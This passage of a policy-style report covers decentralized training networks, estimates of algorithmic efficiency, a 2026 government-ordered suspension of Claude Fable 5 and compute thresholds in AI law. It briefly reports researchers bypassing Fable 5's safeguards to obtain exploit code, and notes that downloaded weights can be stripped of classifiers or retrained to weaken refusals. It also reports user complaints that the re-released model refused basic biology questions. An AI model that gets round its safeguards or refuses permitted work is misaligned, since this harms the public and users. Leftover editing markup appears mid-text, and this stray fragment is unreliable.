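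If companies stopped releasing open-weight models, the more useful insurance for the first few years would be to train the last one further, as Reliquary did with Teutonic-I. A network's own pre-trained models would become valuable only later, once the last company model was so old that a network could train a better one.

A network's protection also depends on why companies stop releasing open models. If they closed their models to earn more money, a network could carry on as before. If they stopped because chips were scarce, the network would have to compete for the same chips. It would also lose stronger models' answers as training data if American companies kept blocking that kind of copying. A legal ban could also affect networks, though Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

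Decentralized training is one of several ways to keep open-weight models coming if a developer stops publishing them. Half a dozen companies in at least two countries publish weights, so one withdrawal doesn't end the supply. Governments can also pay for a model directly. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Such a project needs a budget, but it avoids the slow connections, unreliable machines and dishonest participants that a decentralized network has to handle. A training network would be essential only if no company or public body with a suitable cluster were willing to publish.

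## How later developers match a capability with less compute

A network that can't gather as much compute as the leading companies can stay close behind them only if it needs less to reach the same capability. Later developers usually need less because of better methods, better training text and distillation. Newer chips also make each operation cheaper. Researchers' estimates of the yearly saving in compute range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

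### From 3 to 60 times a year

If training a model to a given capability took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 10²⁴ now, algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold. Despite the name, most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also count gains from better training text.

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a standard formula for the training loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of text, in which the other letters are constants:

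L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Researchers estimated how much more each parameter and each token counted as the years passed by finding the growth rates that best fit hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, counting only pre-training. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

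Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of loss. They placed models on a single scale of capability C, the basis of Epoch AI's index, and related it to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since each family shares one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed C fell by a factor of

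exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

But k is estimated from only 12 models. The estimate is 5 times a year for the first Llama family, 4 for the second and 20 for Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range is 1 to 50.

text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, directly measured how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he tracked the least compute any developer had used so far to reach it and drew a line through those points over time. The median decline across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold a year.

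A single model can distort these lines. At one score, the compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year, partly because the line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to come from a week's progress in training methods. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average dropped to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

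| Yearly gain | Range | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.5–64× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| 6× | 1–50× | Mostly pre-training, without known distilled models | Ho and colleagues |
| 16–60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Scher |
| 10× | 2–50× | All training, an informal guess | Epoch AI |

Anson Ho, first author of both studies behind the lower figures, made the last guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He now thinks the figure of 3 is too low because it excludes post-training.

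Which of these rates applies to a network depends on which developers it can imitate. Scher's method tracks the most efficient developer at any given time, so a network would have to match that developer to get the same rate. Later models may also have had more training aimed at the tests. Some of the savings in training also shift costs to running the model. In Scher's example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it costs more to run.

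Small developers may also gain less than large ones from the same invention. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models using the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate that the Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of training text account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, and both help more as compute grows. A developer that stayed small would therefore have missed much of the measured progress. The evidence is thin, however, because they tested models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated far beyond that scale.

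### Cheaper chips and published recipes

Better chips lower the price of each operation, but not the number of operations a model needs. At the rental prices Cruz quotes for the Orion-100B run, an operation costs about 30% less on a B200 than on the older A100. The full improvement is larger, because old chips also get cheaper to rent when new ones appear. Reaching a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's, therefore gets cheaper every year. This does little to close the gap with the leading companies, which buy the same chips and usually get them first.

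Published methods help a network more because they are free. Covenant-72B built on DiLoCo and also used a design in the style of Llama 3, a tokenizer from Google's Gemma 3 and DCLM, a public collection of web text. Companies that trail also seem to learn from the leaders. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the 12 developers it covers later improved most in the categories where they had trailed. Imitation could explain this, but a developer's weakest area may simply be the easiest to improve.

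An open-weight base model gives later developers more to work from than any published recipe. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites unnamed people in the field who credit DeepSeek with much of China's catch-up. They say DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other companies close the remaining gap through post-training.

Training data is harder to copy. Epoch AI suspects that better data, including text written by other models, accounts for most of the measured efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek v3, released almost six years apart, have designs that are not that different, although a gain of 10 times a year would make the second about a million times as efficient. The data supplier Surge AI has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A network can download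 what others publish, but most of this material stays private.

Companies also pay for experiments to find out which data and settings work. The final training run uses only a minority of their research computing, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications. A network that gathers just enough chips for one large run has none left for those experiments.

### Distillation

In distillation, the "student" model gets more information from its stronger "teacher" than it would from ordinary text. Suppose a training text contains the words "The capital of Australia is Canberra". In ordinary pre-training the student learns only that "Canberra" came next. A teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.07 and "Melbourne" 0.02, which also tells the student that the other two are plausible mistakes. The student then minimizes

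loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

where the sum runs over every possible next token. This needs the teacher's probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely reveal in full. The alternative is to have the teacher write answers, discard the bad ones and train the student to imitate the rest.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to match a capability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. That figure excludes the compute already used to train the teacher. Because distillation reproduces existing capabilities rather than creating new ones, it can shorten a follower's lag but can't put the follower ahead.

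A company that sells access to a closed model can try to stop others from using it as a teacher, as American companies had done by late 2026. INTELLECT-1 didn't have this problem because its teacher was an open-weight model, and nobody can cut off access to weights that developers have already downloaded. But an open-weight teacher is some months behind the best closed model.

None of the four efficiency estimates measures how much of the catch-up comes from distillation. Ho and colleagues left out the models they knew to be distilled, and Scher points out that they got similar results when they included those models in an appendix. This doesn't show that distillation plays a small role, because developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher model, so both versions of the data probably contain distilled models. Epoch AI also cites researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation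 doesn't explain all of China's catch-up, which seems likely but doesn't estimate its share.

### A formula for the lag

A simple model turns a gap in compute into a lag in years. Suppose a network uses G times less compute than the frontier, frontier compute grows g-fold a year, and efficiency grows a-fold. L years ago, frontier developers used g^L times less compute than they do now, and methods have since become a^L times as efficient. The network matches the frontier of that date if g^L × a^L = G, which gives

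L = ln G / (ln g + ln a)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so g = 5. If efficiency improves threefold a year (a = 3), the lag for a thousandfold gap is 6.91 / 2.71 ≈ 2.6 years. In that time, frontier compute grows about 61-fold and efficiency about 16.5-fold, which multiply to 1,000.

The table shows how the lag in years changes with a. The first compute gap, 25-fold, is roughly that between GPT-4 and Grok 4. The last combines a thousandfold gap with the sixfold loss that Epoch AI extrapolates for a network of 10,000 nodes.

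| Efficiency gain per year | G = 25 | G = 1,000 | G = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 3× | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 6× | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 16× | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The dispute over efficiency has a limited effect on the lag. Raising the estimated efficiency gain from 3 to 60 times a year only halves the lag, because the lag also depends heavily on how fast the frontier's compute grows. Even with no efficiency gains, a thousandfold gap in compute would amount to little more than four years. Since g already includes cheaper chips, adding them separately would count them twice.

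The formula gives the lag at one moment. It stays the same only if the network's compute also grows fivefold a year. If a network kept repeating runs of the same size, G would grow fivefold a year, and the lag would increase by

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 0.59 years

or about seven months, every year.

The lag between models can grow in years even as the difference in their scores shrinks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which models with a fixed training budget eventually converge with models whose budget grows exponentially, both on loss and on typical benchmarks. Loss has a floor and benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so the leading models eventually have little room left to improve on these measures. Similar scores would not show that the fixed-budget model is nearly as useful, because people may care most about tasks that no current test includes.

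### Covenant-72B did worse than the formula

When Covenant-72B came out in March 2026, the frontier was probably about 3,000 times ahead in compute. With a = 3, the formula gives a lag of 3.0 years, so it predicts a model about as good as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. But Covenant-72B was roughly as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which was already behind GPT-4 when Meta released it in July 2023.

Its real lag was therefore about four years. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 13 points higher than the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by the equivalent of about 12.6 points a year (converted using the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5), so the 13-point gap adds about one year to the three since GPT-4. At the slower pace they found before spring 2024, the lag would be more than four and a half years.

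The saving in compute was also small. Covenant AI used only 1.75 times less than Meta had, 32 months later. An efficiency gain of 3 times a year would have reduced Meta's 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by a factor of

3^(32/12) ≈ 19

to about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than INTELLECT-1 used. The actual saving works out at only 1.23 times a year. In other words, Covenant-72B took about 11 times as much compute as the threefold trend implies. If G in the formula is multiplied by 11, the predicted lag rises from 3.0 to 3.8 years, close to the estimate from the index.

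Slow connections probably explain little of this. Under the scaling formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their DiLoCo runs, wasting that much compute would raise the loss by about 12%, but in the largest controlled test of Covenant-72B's training method, the loss was only about 1% higher than in ordinary training. Lidin and colleagues also report that in small experiments on identical text, their method beat ordinary training on some of the same benchmarks. K2, the conventionally trained model from 2024, still needed two-thirds as much compute as LLaMA-2-70B for similar scores.

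The training text, nearly all of it from the web, is a likelier cause. Code and mathematics made up 28% of the short final stage. That was about 4 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the whole run, though web pages also contain some of both. If Epoch AI is right that data has been the biggest source of efficiency gains since 2023, a developer who trains mostly on ordinary web pages misses out on those gains.

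Post-training can also reduce the compute needed to match a capability. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on hard science and math tests by as much as they would have with about 10 times more training compute. Covenant AI fine-tuned the chat version of its model only on examples without reasoning, and Lidin and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning.

The comparison is a little unfair to Covenant-72B because its seven benchmarks mostly cover common sense and general knowledge, where developers have made less visible progress since 2023 than in mathematics and programming. Covenant-72B's chat version scored about two and a half times as high as LLaMA-2-70B's on competition mathematics, and more than one and a half times as high on following instructions. But it scored lower than the older model on BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, with 55.0% against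 63.2%. A broader set of tests might well put the saving above 1.75-fold, but 19-fold is much higher still.

Companies have done much better with similar compute. By Scher's estimate, Alibaba used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Qwen3-30B-A3B in spring 2025, only 1.6 times as much as Covenant AI used a year later. The resulting model beats Qwen2.5-72B, which is far stronger than LLaMA-2-70B. Alibaba may have had help from its larger models, and the estimate excludes their compute.

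Chinese companies can follow more closely than the formula predicts. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With G = 10 and a = 3, the formula gives a lag of about 10 months, but CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only about six months behind. A six-month lag would require a = 20, which is Scher's best guess. The comparison is loose, since a company's compute spending also covers experiments and serving customers. Still, the formula overestimates Z.ai's lag and underestimates Covenant AI's, so no single efficiency rate applies to every follower. A network that could hire people with Z.ai's experience, or persuade them to publish, might gain more than it would from several times as many chips.

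### What could widen the gap

Leading companies can keep their best methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the gains that all developers share from those specific to one company. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers, while the most and least efficient developers differed by up to 61 times. An advantage of that size works in the formula just like a gap in compute. If the frontier had all 61 times and a network had none, it would add

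ln 61 / (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 1.5 years

to the lag. That is an extreme case, because the 61-fold difference is between the best and worst developers, and some leading companies may be far from the best. But secrecy could plausibly cost a network a year, and open weights don't fully cure it, since they reveal a model's design but not the text or the failed experiments behind it.

Reinforcement learning could favor the leaders too. INTELLECT-2 demonstrated that scattered machines can generate the answers, but someone must also build the practice tasks and check the results, and companies spend billions on that work. But the leaders may soon find it harder to extend their lead this way. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rapid growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two years before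 running short of computing capacity. If that growth slows, followers will have time to copy the methods that already work.

The most serious risk for a network is that AI speeds up research inside the leading companies. METR assessed this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and called the risk of still faster acceleration significant. METR's estimate is subjective and covers one company, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. If so, a network is least likely to see the methods that would let it keep up.

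Suppose the leaders' efficiency began to grow 10 times a year while a network's still grew 3 times. Once that had gone on for longer than the lag itself, the network would fall back by another

ln(10/3) / (ln 5 + ln 10) ≈ 0.31 years

or nearly four months, every year, even if its compute kept growing as fast as the frontier's. The leaders would also cover more ground in each of those months, so the difference in capability would grow faster than the lag suggests.

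Ho thinks a runaway acceleration of this kind is unlikely but possible. Many past gains came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, so, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, a shortage of training compute would probably hold back even automated researchers. The shortage would slow the leaders, but it would slow a network with a thousandth of their compute even more.

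## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5: access with and without public weights

People who rely on a closed model can suddenly lose access to it, however far ahead of open-weight models it is. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5, then its best generally available model, three days after releasing it.

### The order and the 19 days that followed

Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to customers worldwide. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing security flaws.

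The US government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. According to an Estonian report from am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), open Fable sessions ended with an error, and new ones ran on the user's default model or Claude Opus 4.8.

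A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or any "foreign person", according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the law is unsettled on whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. A congressional letter of June 18 called the order a significant new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

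The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight series, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order could not have kept this ability from foreigners.

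| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Customers worldwide | Selected partners |
| June 12 | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| June 26 | Nobody outside Anthropic | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | Customers worldwide | US organizations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The count of companies and agencies comes from *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic says the new filter added for its return blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Fable’s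 Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models for testing.

Most customers probably lost little, because they had used Fable 5 for three days at most and still had Opus 4.8. The best open-weight models were months behind the frontier, so many people would have chosen Opus 4.8 over any of them. An order covering all of a company's models would have done far more damage, and that possibility worried people outside the United States. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the pause had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

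### Service, weights and the ability to train

People can use a model through a company's service, hold a copy of its weights, or have the means to train a new one. Anthropic's customers had only ever been able to use Claude Fable 5 through a service, so that was all the suspension took away.

| Kind of access | What it requires | What happens when the developer withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Use through a service | An account and an internet connection | Access ends at once |
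| Possession of the weights | A copy and a machine that can run it | The copy keeps working but gets no updates |
| Ability to train a new model | Chips, training text and expertise for months | Others can eventually make a successor |

A training network adds the ability to train a new model. It gives users the weights only if it publishes them, as Covenant AI did. If the weights couldn't be extracted, users would have only a service, although no single company could switch it off. The ability to train also belongs to the network as a group, so someone with one gaming card can contribute to a run like Pluralis-8B but can't repeat it alone.

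A decentralized training network would not have helped during the Fable 5 suspension. Covenant-72B took at least 91 days to train, so a network that started a similar run on June 12 would have been about a fifth of the way through when Fable 5 returned. Existing open-weight models were available immediately. Networks would matter more if an interruption lasted for years and companies had also stopped publishing weights.

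Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites the events of June 12 as a reason to run open models on one's own machines, where nobody can block them (summarized in Japanese in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地*, 2026). He is right about copies that people already have. But many users of open-weight models pay a company to host them instead. They still have some protection, because several companies can host the same weights and customers can switch hosts without changing models.

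Hosting does not protect a customer's data, however. *Open source*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, relays a Reuters report that outsiders gained access to confidential data sent to MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. According to the security firm Dragos, this happened even when users had asked MiniMax not to store their data. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. A hospital that can't send patient records to anyone else needs both the weights and a machine to run them on.

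### The machine behind a private copy

The memory that a model's weights take up is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to give bytes. Users often round the weights to 4 bits each, which costs some quality. For Covenant-72B that gives

72.7 billion × 4 / 8 ≈ 36 gigabytes

compared with 145 gigabytes at 16 bits. The table applies the same formula to other models. Its rents use the $1.25 an hour that Cruz's account of Orion-100B gives for an A100, on the assumption that this price applies to the version with 80 gigabytes of memory.

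| Model | Weights at 4 bits | A machine that can hold them | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB | – | – |
| Covenant-72B | 36 GB | Two such cards, or one A100 | $1.25 | $900 |
| A model with 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | A server with eight A100s | $10 | $7,200 |
| Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three such servers | $30 | $21,600 |

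A laptop with enough memory can also run the smallest of these models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, has run Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop. Someone who already owns two gaming cards pays only for electricity, about $86 a month if each card draws 400 watts continuously at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A 70-billion-parameter model typically has 80 layers and stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for each token. Each token therefore takes about 328 kilobytes, and an 8,000-token conversation takes 2.6 gigabytes. Two gaming cards could hold Covenant-72B and perhaps four such conversations, enough for a household or a small office.

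Speed depends mainly on how fast a machine can read the weights. A dense model uses all of them for every token, so a gaming card that reads 1 terabyte per second can produce at most about 27 tokens per second with Covenant-72B, whose weights take up 36 gigabytes. With a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, the machine reads only 16 gigabytes per token. Such a model needs a much larger machine but can answer a single user faster.

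People with modest hardware are therefore further behind the frontier than the usual lag suggests. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best model that could run on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that could run on a single graphics card scored 23 points below. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* describes how Mozilla distinguishes the "open frontier" from the "deployable open frontier". Kimi K3 belongs to the open frontier, but most people allowed to download it can't run it.

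### Prices per million tokens

Most people pay a host by the token instead of running a model themselves. The table compares list prices for output tokens.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | 凤凰网 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $40 | Anthropic |
| Best open-weight model, September 2026 | Open | About $15 | Calculated from Mozilla |
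| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | 凤凰网 |

The figure of about $15 is based on Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight model cost 30% as much as Fable 5. The Chinese news article *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026) took its two prices from a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. These prices are the basis for the claim that open-weight models cost about a tenth as much in some uses. In the web-design test behind that comparison, the cheaper model, GLM-5.2, beat Fable 5.

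It would not be better at every job. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. On the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer its answer about 63% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

For some customers that is worth three times the price. Comparing prices per token can also be misleading, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same task. GLM-5.2 would have to use nine times as many output tokens as Fable 5.2 to cost as much.

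The gap may also narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's prices as $8 for input and $40 for output, a fifth lower than its predecessor's. DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August. According to Mozilla, open models account for about a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of revenue. Low prices help users but give companies less reason to keep funding models they give away.

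Running a private copy saves money only if the server stays busy. Counting output alone, a server that costs $10 an hour has to generate about 2.3 million tokens an hour, or 630 per second, to match GLM-5.2's price, and about 70 per second to match Fable 5.2's. A server can reach such speeds by answering many users at once, because it reads the weights once and uses them for every conversation. One person with occasional questions would pay far more per token than a host charges.

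Mozilla cites the payments company Stripe as an example of savings. Stripe cut its costs by 73% by serving open models with a program called vLLM, and now handles 50 million requests a day on a third of the graphics chips it used before. Its earlier use of these chips suggests that Stripe was already running models itself. If so, much of the saving came from better software rather than from giving up a closed model.

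### What people do with the weights

Some uses of open models have too small a market to interest a leading company. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Both examples come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI. They show that such uses are possible, but not how many people benefit.

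Public and humanitarian bodies also want models they can control. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a medical model that researchers in Lausanne built with the Red Cross and adapted to its humanitarian guidelines. The researchers were preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania, so the model's value to patients was still unproven. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that limits on American models give other countries a strong reason to develop their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers.

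Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside. A service returns an answer, but a researcher with the weights can record the activations behind it, change individual parameters and observe the effects. Studying how an ability developed requires more material, such as copies of the model saved during training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The research institute Ai2 released more than most do when it published Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with saved copies, code and training logs. Decentralized training runs could also supply such material. Covenant AI published intermediate versions of its model, and a run with open participation leaves records of who contributed what.

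Adoption of open-weight models has grown quickly where developers can switch models easily. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that their share of token traffic through Vercel, a service that connects applications to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the open share of the whole market. They also count use through a service, so they give little indication of how many people run their own copies.

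Download counts come closer to measuring possession, and most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The lag at the frontier therefore seems to matter much less to people who run models themselves than the debate about it suggests. A university or a large company could train many of these small models without a decentralized training network.

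Mozilla's survey found that 79% of developers who add AI to their applications use open models and 71% use closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those using open models had got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla blames poor tools and a lack of trust, not the models' abilities, though its own data suggest that performance also matters. @IT reports that inadequate performance was the complaint that most distinguished developers who gave up on open models from those who stayed, with a difference of 12 percentage points.

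### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, study the bypass and add a filter before bringing the model back. A developer that discovers a similar problem in published weights can only release a safer version and hope that people switch. Something similar happened when the security company ThreatBook removed its open-source hacking tool, CyberStrikeAI, from the code-sharing site GitHub after attackers used it to automate break-ins. By then, users had made over 1,300 copies there, and independent copies remained online.

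Safeguards are also much weaker once someone else has the weights. Many of Fable 5's protections are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave them out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse, but users can retrain it. Nous Research retrained an Alibaba model to change its values, and the same kind of training can weaken refusals.

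Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much can depend on these protections. They share one underlying model, so publishing Fable 5's weights would in effect have released most of what Anthropic was reserving for vetted partners. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% on a test called CVE Rediscovery and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%.

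When open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models, such abilities soon become available to everyone. In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that this lag was four to seven months for cyberattacks. If that had also held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. Such a large jump may take longer to match, but by August Z.ai had already delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because it was worried about the model's skill at finding security flaws.

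The lag also gives defenders time. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview first to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Each month that open-weight developers cut from the lag leaves one month less for those repairs. A lag short enough to suit a small company can be dangerous for a hospital that takes a year to update its software.

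Defenders of open weights can reply that attackers already have much of this help. Anthropic's test of eight models supports this reply for routine tasks, since even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit that had alarmed the government. But Anthropic says the Amazon researchers' technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, so the test involved nothing that only a frontier model could do and doesn't support the reply for the hardest attacks.

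Another reply is that people can bypass the safeguards on closed models too. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. But a company can watch for new techniques and block them, which makes attacks on its model slower and more expensive even if some succeed. The filters also hinder legitimate work by security staff and biologists. Anthropic lets them apply for looser limits, but they don't need to ask permission with an open-weight model.

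The cost of hardware is a weak barrier, since $10 an hour for a trillion-parameter model would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group that expects to steal millions. How much extra harm public weights cause is still uncertain, because these tests measure what a model can do under favorable conditions, not how many attacks succeed only because the weights are public.

Today's decentralized training networks add almost nothing to the danger. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack would choose a recent Kimi or GLM model over Covenant-72B, which is years behind. That would change if companies stopped publishing weights because their models had become too dangerous and a network then trained an equivalent model.

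The organizers of a network like Covenant-72B's can't withhold the weights for a safety review, as Z.ai did, because every participant already has a complete copy. Dividing the model among participants, as Pluralis does, would let the organizers delay the release.

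## Compute thresholds: rules for a model with many makers

Lawmakers who want special rules for the most capable models need a way to identify them, preferably before training ends. Training compute is useful because a developer can calculate it in advance from the number of parameters and tokens, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Compute is also hard to hide at the frontier. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could train a frontier model, even by combining several sites. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large numbers of chips.

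A decentralized network has no single owner to watch, and Epoch AI warns that many proposals for regulating AI depend on these networks staying far behind the frontier.

### The legal limits and the network runs

The EU's AI Act has two levels. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally count a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The provider, the Act's term for whoever is responsible for the model, must then document it and publish certain information. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the 10²³ figure is indicative and that an earlier draft used 10²².

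The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so carries systemic risk, which brings further duties. *Article 51* also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable, and change the threshold as methods and hardware improve. According to LexBlog, providers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from some of the duties for general-purpose models, unless the model carries systemic risk.

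California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies from 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. In 2025, Aaron Scher, the MIRI researcher who measured catch-up efficiency, and colleagues proposed a treaty that would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one hundredth of that threshold.

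| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose level (10²³) | Share of the proposed treaty limit (10²⁴) | Increase needed to reach 10²⁵ | Increase needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 7 × 10²⁰ | Below | 0.07% | 14,000× | 140,000× |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | Below | 3% | 320× | 3,200× |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Below | 6% | 170× | 1,700× |
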